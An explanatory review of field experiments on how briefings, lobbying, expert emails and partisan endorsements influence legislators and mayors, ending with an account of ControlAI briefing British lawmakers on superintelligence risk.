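*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) gives the fullest account. Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of legislators, in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state. The experiment covered 76 of the 99 members and 16 bills, nearly all the veterans' bills of that session. A random draw picked four bills for each legislator. Zelizer then talked with each legislator for about 15 minutes, bringing a one-page report on each of the four bills.

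One report covered a bill about a state scholarship that stopped paying once a student had taken a certain number of course credits. Students training as military officers have to take extra courses, so they could lose two semesters of support. The bill would have excluded those courses from the count, costing the state more than $200,000 a year. The report described the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost, and listed the sponsors. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

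All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting. He briefed 74 of them in person and one by phone, and an assistant stood in for the other. The legislators had few other sources for this information. The legislature was part-time, with little staff, and had abolished its veterans committee a few years earlier. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. After the committee closed, the share of veterans' bills that the typical house member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%.

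Legislators knew the briefings were a new service from the caucus. They did not know that Zelizer would check their cosponsorships, so they had little reason to sign a bill just to please him.

### Sixty per cent, or one in twenty

The 76 legislators and 16 bills made 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. A random draw put a quarter of these pairs in the briefed group.

| | Briefed | Not briefed |
|---|---|---|
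| Legislator–bill combinations | 304 | 912 |
| Cosponsored | 41 | 74 |
| Cosponsorship rate | 13.5% | 8.1% |

The difference is 5.4 percentage points, or 5.0 after adjusting for the fact that some bills are more popular than others and some legislators sign more than others. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, the published version, presents this as a 60% increase over the baseline. In a 2022 interview, Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he said that talking to 20 legislators convinced one to cosponsor. The two figures sound very different, but they come from the same five points:

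5.0 ÷ 8.1 = 0.62, an increase of about 60%

1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 legislators briefed for each extra cosponsor.

Out of 100 legislators, about eight would cosponsor a given bill without a briefing, and about 13 would if all of them were briefed. The percentage increase is large mainly because so few legislators cosponsor any particular bill.

The figure of 20 applies to a single bill, but each meeting covered four. The 304 briefings, given in 76 meetings, produced 41 cosponsorships, compared with about 25 expected at the unbriefed rate (304 × 0.081). That is 16 extra cosponsorships, or about one for every five meetings, which is a good use of an intern's time. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points, which ranges from a one-fifth increase in the cosponsorship rate to slightly more than a doubling.

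The extra signatures came mostly from legislators who already liked the sponsor's work, which Zelizer measured by how often they had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average record of cosponsoring them, 10.7% signed a bill after a briefing, compared with 5.1% without one. Among those who rarely supported the sponsor, the briefing made almost no difference. Briefings led some likely supporters to back bills publicly, which widened the gap in cosponsorship between them and other legislators.

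The briefings had about the same effect on bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as on bills that did not (5.2). If they had only reminded legislators that the bills existed, the effect should have been smaller for bills that reached the floor, because every legislator eventually hears about those. This suggests that legislators learned something from the content, although the test is weak because it includes only 16 bills.

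### The bill with a mistake in it

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed the bill, and Zelizer's briefings on it were critical. It was also the only bill that anybody voted against, so it provides the experiment's only evidence on roll-call votes.

Briefed legislators were 16 percentage points less likely than the others to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. That works out to yes votes from 16 of the 21 briefed legislators, compared with 51 of the 55 who had not heard about the error. Abstaining counts as opposition because a bill needs a majority of all 99 members. If the briefed legislators had voted like the rest, there would have been three or four more yes votes. Only the difference in votes is large enough to be unlikely by chance, and barely so. Zelizer concedes that picking one bill after seeing the results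 makes false positives more likely.

He finds it reassuring that the briefed legislators turned against a flawed bill, but the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. Their unbriefed colleagues supported the corrected version. The briefed legislators seem to have remembered the warning about the error and missed the correction, which is a risk with any briefing given weeks before a decision.

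### The 2016 replication

Zelizer repeated the experiment the next year with 81 legislators and 16 new veterans' bills. This time he was one of two briefers, and he met 25 of the 29 legislators randomly assigned to him. They cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he was assigned to brief them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group.

Most of that gap was due to chance, because two bills that were popular anyway had come up unusually often in the draw for his briefings. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) adjusts for this and estimates the effect at 4.0 points, with a plausible range from about −2 to 10. *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (Zelizer, 2018) reports 4.4 points using slightly different methods. Both are close to the first year's 5.0, but the replication alone can't rule out an effect of zero. Pooling both years for legislators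 who shared an office gives 4.5 points, with a range of roughly 1 to 8.

### What office-mates pick up

Most members of this legislature shared a suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. Their assistants sat together in a common room, and Zelizer, who had a desk in one of these rooms, noticed that they talked all day. If information from a briefing spread, it would most likely reach the legislators in the same suite. Because the briefings were assigned at random, whether a legislator had a briefed office-mate was also random, so Zelizer could measure cue-taking without asking anyone about it.

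Zelizer combined the two years in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* and concluded that cue-taking influences a large share of legislators' positions. In his dissertation, he estimated that having a briefed office-mate raised cosponsorship by 3.5 points, nearly 80% of the effect of being briefed oneself. He put the ratio at about 60% in the Niskanen Center interview, but it is imprecise because both effects are uncertain. When both office-mates were briefed on the same bill, the effect was 11.8 points, more than the sum of the two separate effects.

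Zelizer wrote in a summary for the London School of Economics that briefed legislators began to sign from about the eighth week of a 14-week session, but their office-mates followed only from the tenth or even twelfth week. The effect on office-mates was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Legislators apparently look to a colleague only when they will soon have to vote.

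This result calls for caution because it rests mainly on one session. The effect of having a briefed office-mate was 0.0 points in the first year and 6.4 in the second. More recent experiments also give reason for doubt. American University's *Understanding Legislative Negotiation Conference Program* (2022) describes trials in three state legislatures in which researchers told members how much support randomly chosen bills had among their peers. Members revised their guesses about whether the bills would pass, but they didn't change their own positions. Both results could be right, since a count of supporters is much less than advice from a trusted friend. Fong's study of Congress, which looked at colleagues who had chosen to work together, also supports the idea that the relationship matters.

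Even if the pooled figures are right, a campaigner would not get a cascade. Briefing one member of each two-person office would win one cosponsor for every 12 or 13 briefings, instead of one for every 22.

### From cosponsors to laws

The two experiments do not show that briefings changed any law. Every bill was explained to some legislators and not to others, so there were no unbriefed bills for comparison. More cosponsors might persuade leaders to give a bill time on the floor, but the experiments could not detect that.

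Fifteen of the 32 bills reached the floor over the two years. Zelizer reports that those that failed in the first year typically did so because of their cost. The scholarship bill died even though few politicians want to be seen taking money from future soldiers. It needed $200,000 from a tight state budget, and a few extra signatures would not have changed that.

Zelizer ran another set of experiments that could, in principle, show whether discussion changes what happens to a bill. New members of the same legislature had a bipartisan caucus. Each offered at least two bills and presented one, chosen at random, to the caucus. In the first experiment, 16 members offered 45 bills, but only nine members turned up, which left 25 bills to study.

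*Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change* reports that, across two such experiments, bills chosen for discussion got about twice as much support from caucus members as those not chosen. The effect was similar within and across party lines. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, reanalysed the data and got the same results. Discussion raised cosponsorship by 4.9 points among members who attended the meetings. The increase across the whole chamber was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance with the original method.

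The discussed bills were no more likely to be amended or to become law, but this is weak evidence that discussion has no effect. In the first experiment, 29% of the undiscussed bills became law, and discussion lowered the rate by an estimated 5 points, with a margin of error of about 35 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with discussion doubling a bill's chances or eliminating them. The same experiment suggested that discussion made members of the other party more likely to vote for a bill. They voted yes 63% of the time on undiscussed bills and 73% of the time on discussed ones, and adjusting for ideology widened the gap from 10 points to 35. Only eight bills came to a vote, so neither gap deserves much weight.

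### Three lobbyists, four failures

The second briefer in 2016 was an elderly, disabled veteran who volunteered as an advocate for veterans, led his own group and interviewed legislators on a public-access television show. He had the same information as Zelizer and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but his meetings had no detectable effect.

Camp and colleagues combined this trial with three others in a Northern state, whose legislature is much more professional, with high salaries and year-round sessions. There, a college's in-house lobbyist and the president of a college trade association sent legislators information about state funding for higher education. The funding consisted of budget items, which legislators cannot cosponsor, so the researchers counted tweets of support instead. The lobbyist considered such tweets a "win" he could show his superiors.

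The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Experiment | Who briefed, and how | Support without briefing | Support with briefing | Estimated effect in points (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Volunteer advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| North, 2016 | College lobbyist, two emails | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
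| North, 2017 | Same lobbyist, email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| North, 2018 | Trade association president, email | 0% | 0% | 0 (up to about 3) |

The published standard error for 2018 is zero because nobody in either group tweeted. This understates the uncertainty, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3% when none of 96 people do something.

All four experiments therefore make an effect above about 3 points unlikely. That is below the 5 points Zelizer found in 2015, so the lobbyists did not turn many legislators into public supporters. The experiments are weaker evidence against a proportional effect like Zelizer's, because tweets were so rare that a point or two would have been a large proportional change. In 2017, seven legislators tweeted about the programme without receiving the research on it, and five did so after receiving it. A 60% increase, like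 the one in the veterans' experiment, would have been only 2 points, which is still inside the range.

The 2016 and 2017 trials in the North also tested the effect of sending research, rather than of lobbying as a whole. Every legislator received an email asking for a tweet, but the lobbyist sent the research only to those chosen at random. If the request alone was enough to prompt the few who were willing to tweet, the research could have added little. In 2018 the researchers avoided this problem by sending the control group nothing. But dozens of colleges were lobbying on the same issue that year, so legislators in both groups were still hearing about it.

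### Lobbying over dinner

One experiment did find a large effect from lobbying. For *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided a legislature into three groups. The firm requested meetings in the capitol with members of one group, meetings in a restaurant with members of another, and no meetings with the third. At both kinds of meeting, which were often with the legislator's staff, the lobbyist made the same request, that the legislator support a state policy and say so on social media.

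Meetings at the capitol had no effect. In Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers identify the legislature as California's and report that support for the policy was over 25 percentage points higher among legislators lobbied socially than in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points. The larger figure probably describes the legislators who came to a restaurant, and the smaller one everyone who was invited.

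California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40, and 12 points is about five people. The result is striking, but it rests on a small number of decisions, and nobody seems to have replicated it. One of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner in a lobbying firm. That gave academics access to this sort of work, but it is also a reason to want a replication by somebody else. The dinners were least effective with legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's, which fits Zelizer's finding that briefings mostly move people who already lean towards the sponsor.

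### Why the results differ

Camp and colleagues favour an explanation based on trust. A caucus staffer works for the legislators and gains nothing if a bill passes, whereas a lobbyist represents someone who wants something from them. Legislators may sensibly discount what lobbyists tell them, even when it is true.

The 2016 trial in the South is the only direct test of this, because the two briefers worked in the same legislature on the same bills. Zelizer's estimated effect was 4.0 points and the advocate's was −1.2. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 5.2-point gap has a standard error of nearly 4, so a gap that size could easily arise by chance. Zelizer urged caution in the Niskanen Center interview because he did not observe the advocate's meetings and did not know whether the advocate kept to the prepared material. Another concern is that Zelizer, the successful briefer,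 had designed the experiment.

Distrust can't be the whole explanation, since the lobbyist in California wanted something too. Meeting in a restaurant probably made the legislators more attentive, because phones and colleagues interrupt office meetings and an email is one of hundreds. Several legislators in the North, for example, replied to the college lobbyist with a form letter about the importance of education. But attention isn't the whole explanation either, since Zelizer was an unpaid intern who provided no dinner.

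How much legislators already knew probably matters more. The veterans' bills were new and obscure, and in 2015 nobody else was explaining them. The programmes in the North already existed, and colleges asked about them every year. A legislator with a college in the district would have had a view long before the email arrived. Similarly, in Butler and Nickerson's *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, the poll results that changed votes in New Mexico were about a new proposal.

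Timing also differed. Zelizer briefed legislators mid-session, while they were still deciding what to sign, whereas the Northern emails went out when the budget was nearly settled. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mostly give information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already agree with them, so that these allies can do more, rather than trying to change minds. If so, an experiment that counts changed minds late in the process would miss the main effect of lobbying. A lobbyist who helps a friendly chair draft a clause in January may have more influence than one who emails 200 legislators in May, and none of these experiments would have detected that influence.

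Chance could plausibly explain any of the positive results. Zelizer's 2015 effect is about three times its standard error, which is respectable, but it comes from one chamber and one briefer. The safest reading is that a short, neutral explanation persuades a few more legislators to publicly support a bill when the bill is obscure and easy to like and the explanation comes from someone they see as working for them. It is unclear whether such briefings do more than that, or whether outsiders can do the same.

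Contact from voters may influence legislators more than briefings do. Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of a bill for smoke-free workplaces, and those chosen were 8 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Zelizer estimates that his briefings had roughly a third of that effect. This is only a rough comparison because the bills and outcomes were different. But it suggests that advocates need not choose between informing the public and briefing legislators, since a legislator who understands a bill and has also heard from constituents about it has two reasons to act.

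### From veterans' bills to catastrophic risks

Veterans' benefits are popular and fairly cheap, and had few organised opponents in this state. Zelizer expects much smaller effects on issues that bring legislators "a ton of phone calls" and pressure from their party. On climate policy, an intern with a one-page report would therefore have a better chance of persuading a legislator on an obscure building standard than on a carbon tax.

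Antimicrobial resistance is a closer parallel. Briefings would probably win the PASTEUR Act some more cosponsors, but its main obstacle is money, as with the scholarship bill.

It is harder to tell how far these findings apply to AI. Many legislators know little about how people might lose control of advanced systems, and briefings seem to work best where information is scarce. But Zelizer's reports described problems that nobody disputed. Someone briefing a legislator on superintelligence has to persuade them that a disputed danger is real, and that a remedy is worth supporting even though powerful companies may resist it. None of the experiments tested persuasion this difficult. Campaign groups such as ControlAI, which briefs British parliamentarians on superintelligence, also resemble the advocate more than the caucus intern, because they want a particular policy. Trials in the US Congress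 and with mayors in Brazil come closer to testing what outside experts can do.

Support won quietly may also disappear once the public notices. In the legislature Zelizer studied, a first-term Democrat proposed requiring booster seats in cars for children up to age 12. He presented the bill to the new members' caucus, where a Republican signed on. The state senate passed it unanimously, and two-thirds of the house voted for it, including most Republicans.

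While the bill awaited the governor's signature, Tea Party activists, who oppose most new regulation, found out about it, and conservative radio took up the story. Legislators called the bill back and killed it; two-thirds of the house now opposed it. The Republican from the caucus withdrew his signature, and Republicans also withdrew support from the sponsor's other bills.

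## Expert evidence for Congress, mayors and state legislators

Zelizer explained veterans' bills to fewer than a hundred legislators at a time, mostly in person. In the legislative experiment closest to AI risk, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy.

### Emails about AI

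Each office received a randomly assigned email. Some emails gave expert information about AI, some told a story, and those to the control group only described the think tank. According to an article reposted by The Living Library, the stories included the growing competition between the US and China and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Each email also presented AI mainly as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

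The researchers counted the offices that clicked on links to further material and those that registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information raised this engagement by 28% compared with the control group and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that either works better. The emails about ethics did as well as those about competition. Expert information and stories both worked better in states with less experience of AI policy, which fits Zelizer's finding that briefings help most where information is scarce.

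These percentage increases probably reflect small absolute effects, because few people click on links in unsolicited emails. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed state legislators policy briefs about childhood trauma, and only 2–3% clicked (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*). If 3% of a control group engages with an email, a 34% increase adds about one office per hundred.

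A click is also weak evidence that policy will change. An assistant may have clicked, and a legislator who opposes regulating AI has as much reason to read about it as one who supports it. Some email security programs open links automatically to check them for viruses. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but someone who attends still has to decide that the problem is serious, choose a remedy and find the votes for it. Schiff and Schiff studied how to get legislators' attention, and their results are useful for that, but they are a poor guide to how an office would respond to a warning about losing control of AI, because wrongful arrests and competition with China are much more familiar problems.

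### Matching researchers with congressional offices

Max Crowley and Taylor Scott of Pennsylvania State University have a service, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, that introduces legislators' aides to academics who study what the aides are working on. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested it in 2019 in a trial with 96 US congressional offices and 226 researchers, which they describe in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*.

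The service's staff first asked aides about their goals in child and family policy and what they needed to know. They then chose researchers with the right expertise, trained them in how Congress works and what the law counts as lobbying, and arranged meetings. An aide could ask for a fact sheet, an expert witness or comments on a draft bill. The researchers did no lobbying. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. In the control group, offices received only publicly available research materials and researchers got a standard training course.

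Over the next six months the offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation, of which 405 concerned children and families. Coders found language about research in 108 of these 405. The number of offices that introduced at least one child and family bill with research language was 23% higher in the group that received the service. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind, and had not differed in their use of research language beforehand. The service therefore seems to have changed how offices wrote these bills, which was its aim, without leading more offices to introduce them.

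The published percentages imply that the researchers analysed only 92 offices, 60 of which introduced a bill with research language. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 23% increase is relative or in percentage points. If the two groups were the same size, it means about six extra offices in the first case and about eleven in the second. *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* (Scott, 2024), a popular article by one of the service's designers, describes the result as 23% more *bills*, but the paper counted offices.

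"Research language" was also a broad category. It included both citing a study and calling for one, which is a common way for politicians to delay a decision. The coders did not assess whether a bill used the evidence correctly, and many bills introduced in Congress never pass.

The aides who received the service valued research 7% more highly as a way of understanding issues. They did not value it more as a direct basis for policy or as support for positions they already held. Crowley and colleagues suggest that the service built trust between aides and researchers, which may have encouraged open-ended discussion and left less attention for specific policy questions. They add that some scholars think research more often influences policy by gradually changing how policymakers see a problem. If so, an expert who wants to influence a law may have to start talking to policymakers long before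 there is a bill.

### Seventy-five emails in a pandemic

Because personal introductions take a lot of staff time, the same group tested a cheaper service, SCOPE, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It emailed researchers' fact sheets to state legislators. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, selected just over 4,000 legislators who sat on health committees and randomly assigned three-quarters of them to receive the emails. The team limited the control group to a quarter because they thought it unethical to withhold information from more people in a crisis.

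Each legislator in the larger group received up to 75 emails over about a year, as did their staff. The emails came in the researcher's own name, with a brief explanation of why the subject mattered at that moment, a link to a one- or two-page fact sheet and an offer to answer questions. The topics included masks, drug use and violence, and many came from questions that congressional aides had asked the matching service. On average, each fact sheet led to about two real exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify.

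The researchers measured the effect by searching the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for around 200 phrases associated with research. They did not look at bills or votes. Legislators who received the emails published 24% more posts containing these phrases, with a plausible range of 4% to 48%. The table gives the average number of such posts per legislator over 16 months. The percentages come from a statistical model, so they do not exactly match the averages.

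| Type of research language | No emails | Emails | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.36 | 1.59 | +24% |
| Concepts, such as "risk factors" | 0.91 | 1.12 | +28% |
| Data and analysis | 0.10 | 0.17 | +67% |
| Producing new knowledge | 0.08 | 0.05 | −69% |

Scott and colleagues estimate that the programme produced 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators who were sent the emails. Most of the increase came from concepts that the fact sheets themselves used, so legislators may have picked up some vocabulary without changing their minds about anything. The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate. The fall in the last row could mean that legislators who had plenty of evidence saw less need for new studies, but such posts were rare in both groups. (The paper's abstract gives this fall as 31%, apparently by misreading a ratio of 0.31.)

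Purtle and colleagues' briefs had no detectable effect on what legislators posted. SCOPE's emails were more frequent, came from named researchers and arrived during an emergency that every health committee was dealing with. Any of these might explain the difference in results. Scott and colleagues caution against applying their result to other periods or to subjects such as climate change.

### Reminder letters in Brazil

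The best evidence that research can change policy, and not just what politicians say or sign, comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body that trains and represents local governments. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable power over local services and taxes, so a mayor's decision can be enough to change a policy.

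The researchers first tested whether local politicians care about research. They asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each official had tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and could give up some to see the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

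Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it. The researchers described the change with a weight, π, given to the study:

new estimate = old estimate + π × (study's result − old estimate).

A weight of 0 means the official ignored the study, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted its result. The average weight was about 0.37. For example, an official who expected a gain of 0.6 (in standard deviations, a common unit for test scores) and then read about a gain of 0.2 would typically lower the estimate to about 0.45. But 28% of officials did not change their estimates, and 15% moved them away from the study's result. Some of this is due to rounding, because officials could only answer in steps of 0.1.

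The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than statistics would justify. A study in Colombia had nearly eleven times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under some simplifying assumptions, officials should have given it nearly eleven times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. Politicians who read research may therefore still give small studies too much weight, which helps campaigners who have such studies to cite.

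Hjort and colleagues ran their main experiment at a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research about letters reminding taxpayers when a tax is due, that they could be fined for not paying, and that most people pay on time. A local instructor presented the results of several trials, including one in Peru in which simple letters raised compliance by 10%. Mayors also took away a short printed summary.

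About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% were using reminders, and the researchers estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10 percentage points. They compared all the invited mayors with all those not invited, then adjusted for the invited mayors who stayed away. Comparing mayors who attended with those who didn't would have been misleading, because keener or better-educated mayors were probably more likely both to attend and to use reminders.

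An invitation alone therefore raised the use of reminders by about four points (0.38 × 10). The effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The estimate also relies on what officials said over the phone, although tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to make the mayor look good, gave similar answers. If the central estimate is right, a few short sessions led about 34 municipalities to adopt a policy they would not otherwise have had.

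This is an impressive return, but reminder letters are close to an ideal case because information was all that mayors lacked. The letters are cheap and easy to send. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and no industry loses business when a town asks people to pay on time. Several randomized trials had shown that the letters work, and a third of municipalities already used some version of them. Hjort and colleagues chose the policy partly for these reasons and acknowledge that this choice made success more likely.

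A carbon tax or a limit on the most powerful AI systems differs from the Brazilian case in nearly every respect. It imposes costs on organised opponents and needs a majority in a legislature. Its benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen, and no trial can show in advance how well it would prevent one. Some policies on antimicrobial resistance, such as Sweden's comparisons of doctors' prescribing, are closer to the Brazilian case.

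It is also unclear how much the research itself mattered to the mayors. The session may have worked just by telling them that reminder letters existed, or by drawing their attention to unpaid taxes. The second explanation seems less likely, because the session had no effect on the use of financial rewards for prompt payment, another common way of collecting tax. But the researchers cannot rule out that a trusted organisation could have had the same effect by recommending the letters without presenting any evidence.

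### Evidence against the party line

Unlike reminder letters, many policies are associated with the left or the right, and a politician may reject evidence that favours the other side. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) tested this in a national survey of American state and local policymakers about needle exchanges for drug users, bans on genetically modified (GM) crops and rent control.

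Lee chose these subjects because expert findings about them are awkward for different parties. Evidence that needle exchanges reduce the spread of HIV is unwelcome to many Republicans. Democrats are more likely to find it awkward that scientists generally consider GM food safe and that most economists think rent control does more harm than good. Lee compared policymakers who read the evidence with others who didn't, and compared answers before and after reading. Those who read the evidence moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards it, whether or not it suited their party.

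Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, re-ran the analysis from Lee's published data and got almost exactly the same results. This shows that the calculations are sound, but not that a new group of officials would answer the same way.

Daniel Bergan, who ran the New Hampshire email experiment, later tested with three colleagues whether the quality of the evidence matters. For Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, they surveyed 232 elected local officials about rent control, cash assistance, a policing strategy and "stand your ground" self-defence laws. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised officials' support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, made hardly any difference. The result is encouraging, but the researchers recruited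 from a database of more than 15,000 officials, and the few who answered may be unusually interested in research.

Both experiments tested rent control. Support fell among officials who read Lee's evidence against it and rose among those who read Bergan's evidence in its favour. Both groups responded reasonably to what they read. But an official who is open to evidence and has no time to look for it depends heavily on whoever selects it, and in ordinary politics that is often a lobbyist.

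Lee's evidence came from fields where most experts agree. Experts disagree about the danger of losing control of AI, so an official could hear opposite views from two well-qualified people. Surveys also measure what people say when nobody is pressuring them. A Democrat who privately changes their mind about rent control may still vote for it if tenants' groups fill the public gallery.

### Who endorses the idea

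Lee's respondents were given the evidence. In their normal work, officials first decide whether to read it, and party seems to matter more at that point. *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* (Pereira, 2021) showed this in a field experiment with Welcoming America, an advocacy group that had developed a certification programme for local governments that make immigrants feel included.

In February 2018 the group emailed 18,741 elected city and county officials about the programme. Salt Lake County in Utah had already adopted it with support from both parties, so the emails could truthfully carry an endorsement from a local Republican, a local Democrat or both. The quotation was the same in every version. The researcher then checked whether officials clicked any of the links.

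Among officials who opened the email, 38.3% clicked on something, a surprisingly high rate. They were 4.1 percentage points (about a tenth) less likely to click if the endorsement came from the other party rather than their own. Democrats accounted for most of the effect. Nobody was watching, so the officials could not have been trying to impress voters or colleagues.

In this experiment, a joint endorsement from both parties did no better than one from the opposing party, even where elections were close. If officials had been using the endorsements only to guess how moderate the policy was, the joint endorsement should have done better. Pereira thinks party loyalty explains the results better, although the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations. A campaign that emails politicians might get more readers by sending Republicans a Republican's endorsement and Democrats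 a Democrat's.

However, immigration was already a bitter subject in 2018, and many officials would have had firm views. Pereira suspects that endorsements matter even more on obscure issues, because officials have less other information. Zelizer's briefings offer some support, since legislators mainly signed the bills of colleagues they already tended to back. AI policy was fairly obscure until recently. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) uses case studies and a survey to examine how early AI policymaking in American states, which had seemed bipartisan, began to divide the parties. If that continues, who signs an email about AI could matter as much as the evidence in it.

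### Advisers inside the legislature

A legislature can employ its own experts instead of relying on whoever happens to email. The US Congress did this through the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), set up under a 1972 law. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Committees asked for studies, which the office's staff wrote with help from outside panels. OTA produced about 750 reports in a little over two decades, setting out the options and usually leaving the choice to Congress.

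Some of these reports seem to have affected decisions. In 1983 the office reviewed research on lie detectors and found little scientific support for using them to screen employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them this way. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, so the report was only one cause. Supporters also say the office's criticism of a plan to buy new computers for the Social Security Administration saved $368 million, compared with the office's annual budget of roughly $20 million.

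The office had less influence when it contradicted something a president badly wanted. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The programme continued, and some conservatives resented the office for years.

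Congress closed the office in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers and promised to cut spending, starting with their own institution. Critics said its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to be useful. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office had become carefully neutral because it had to serve committee leaders from both parties. That made its work credible but left few members with a strong reason to fight for it. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an unsuccessful attempt to save it.

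Other bodies have since taken on part of the work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a large science and technology team in 2019 and has published assessments of AI. Individual members also take on scientists for a year or so. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers at NASA, describes advising Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. Like Zelizer as a caucus intern, such an adviser has the advantage of working for the legislators, and can explain a bill on the day it matters. But each one helps a single office and then leaves, taking much of the knowledge with them.

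Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is much smaller than the American office was. It began in 1989 with money from donors. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made POST permanent in 2001. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a summary of a few pages that outside experts check before publication. MPs, peers and scientists sit on its board. POST doesn't make recommendations either. A short note can be ready in months, which avoids the delays that annoyed members of Congress.

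Evidence about the influence of both offices comes mainly from interviews, case studies and counts of requests and citations. These are better evidence that politicians used the offices' work than that it changed a decision. A 2017 study of the British Parliament by Caroline Kenny and colleagues found that MPs, peers and their staff valued research for scrutinising the government and understanding a subject, but also used it to support views they already held. They cared a great deal about whether the source was credible. An MP can therefore get a neutral account of a technology from POST, but will have to look elsewhere for an argument that it is dangerous enough to need a new law.

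## Briefing UK parliamentarians on superintelligence

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In autumn 2024 it began asking British lawmakers for meetings. It had no contacts in Parliament and only about three people on the project. Most of the lawmakers knew little about AI. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had publicly supported its campaign, and that September a Labour MP introduced a bill that ControlAI had written.

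### Forty-five minutes with a lawmaker

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, has given well over a hundred of these briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the ones up to May 2025. The team first approached lawmakers who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, and cold emails to everyone else worked better than expected. Lawmakers get so much correspondence that they often miss the first email or two, so the team kept writing. After each meeting, García Martínez tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

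A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. About 80–85% of the lawmakers knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots, and one aide said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Lawmakers therefore had little information, as was the case with the veterans' bills that Zelizer explained.

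The briefers start by showing lawmakers a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with the list of people who signed it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The briefers start with the statement rather than the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction because a lawmaker would reasonably ask how a campaigner knows.

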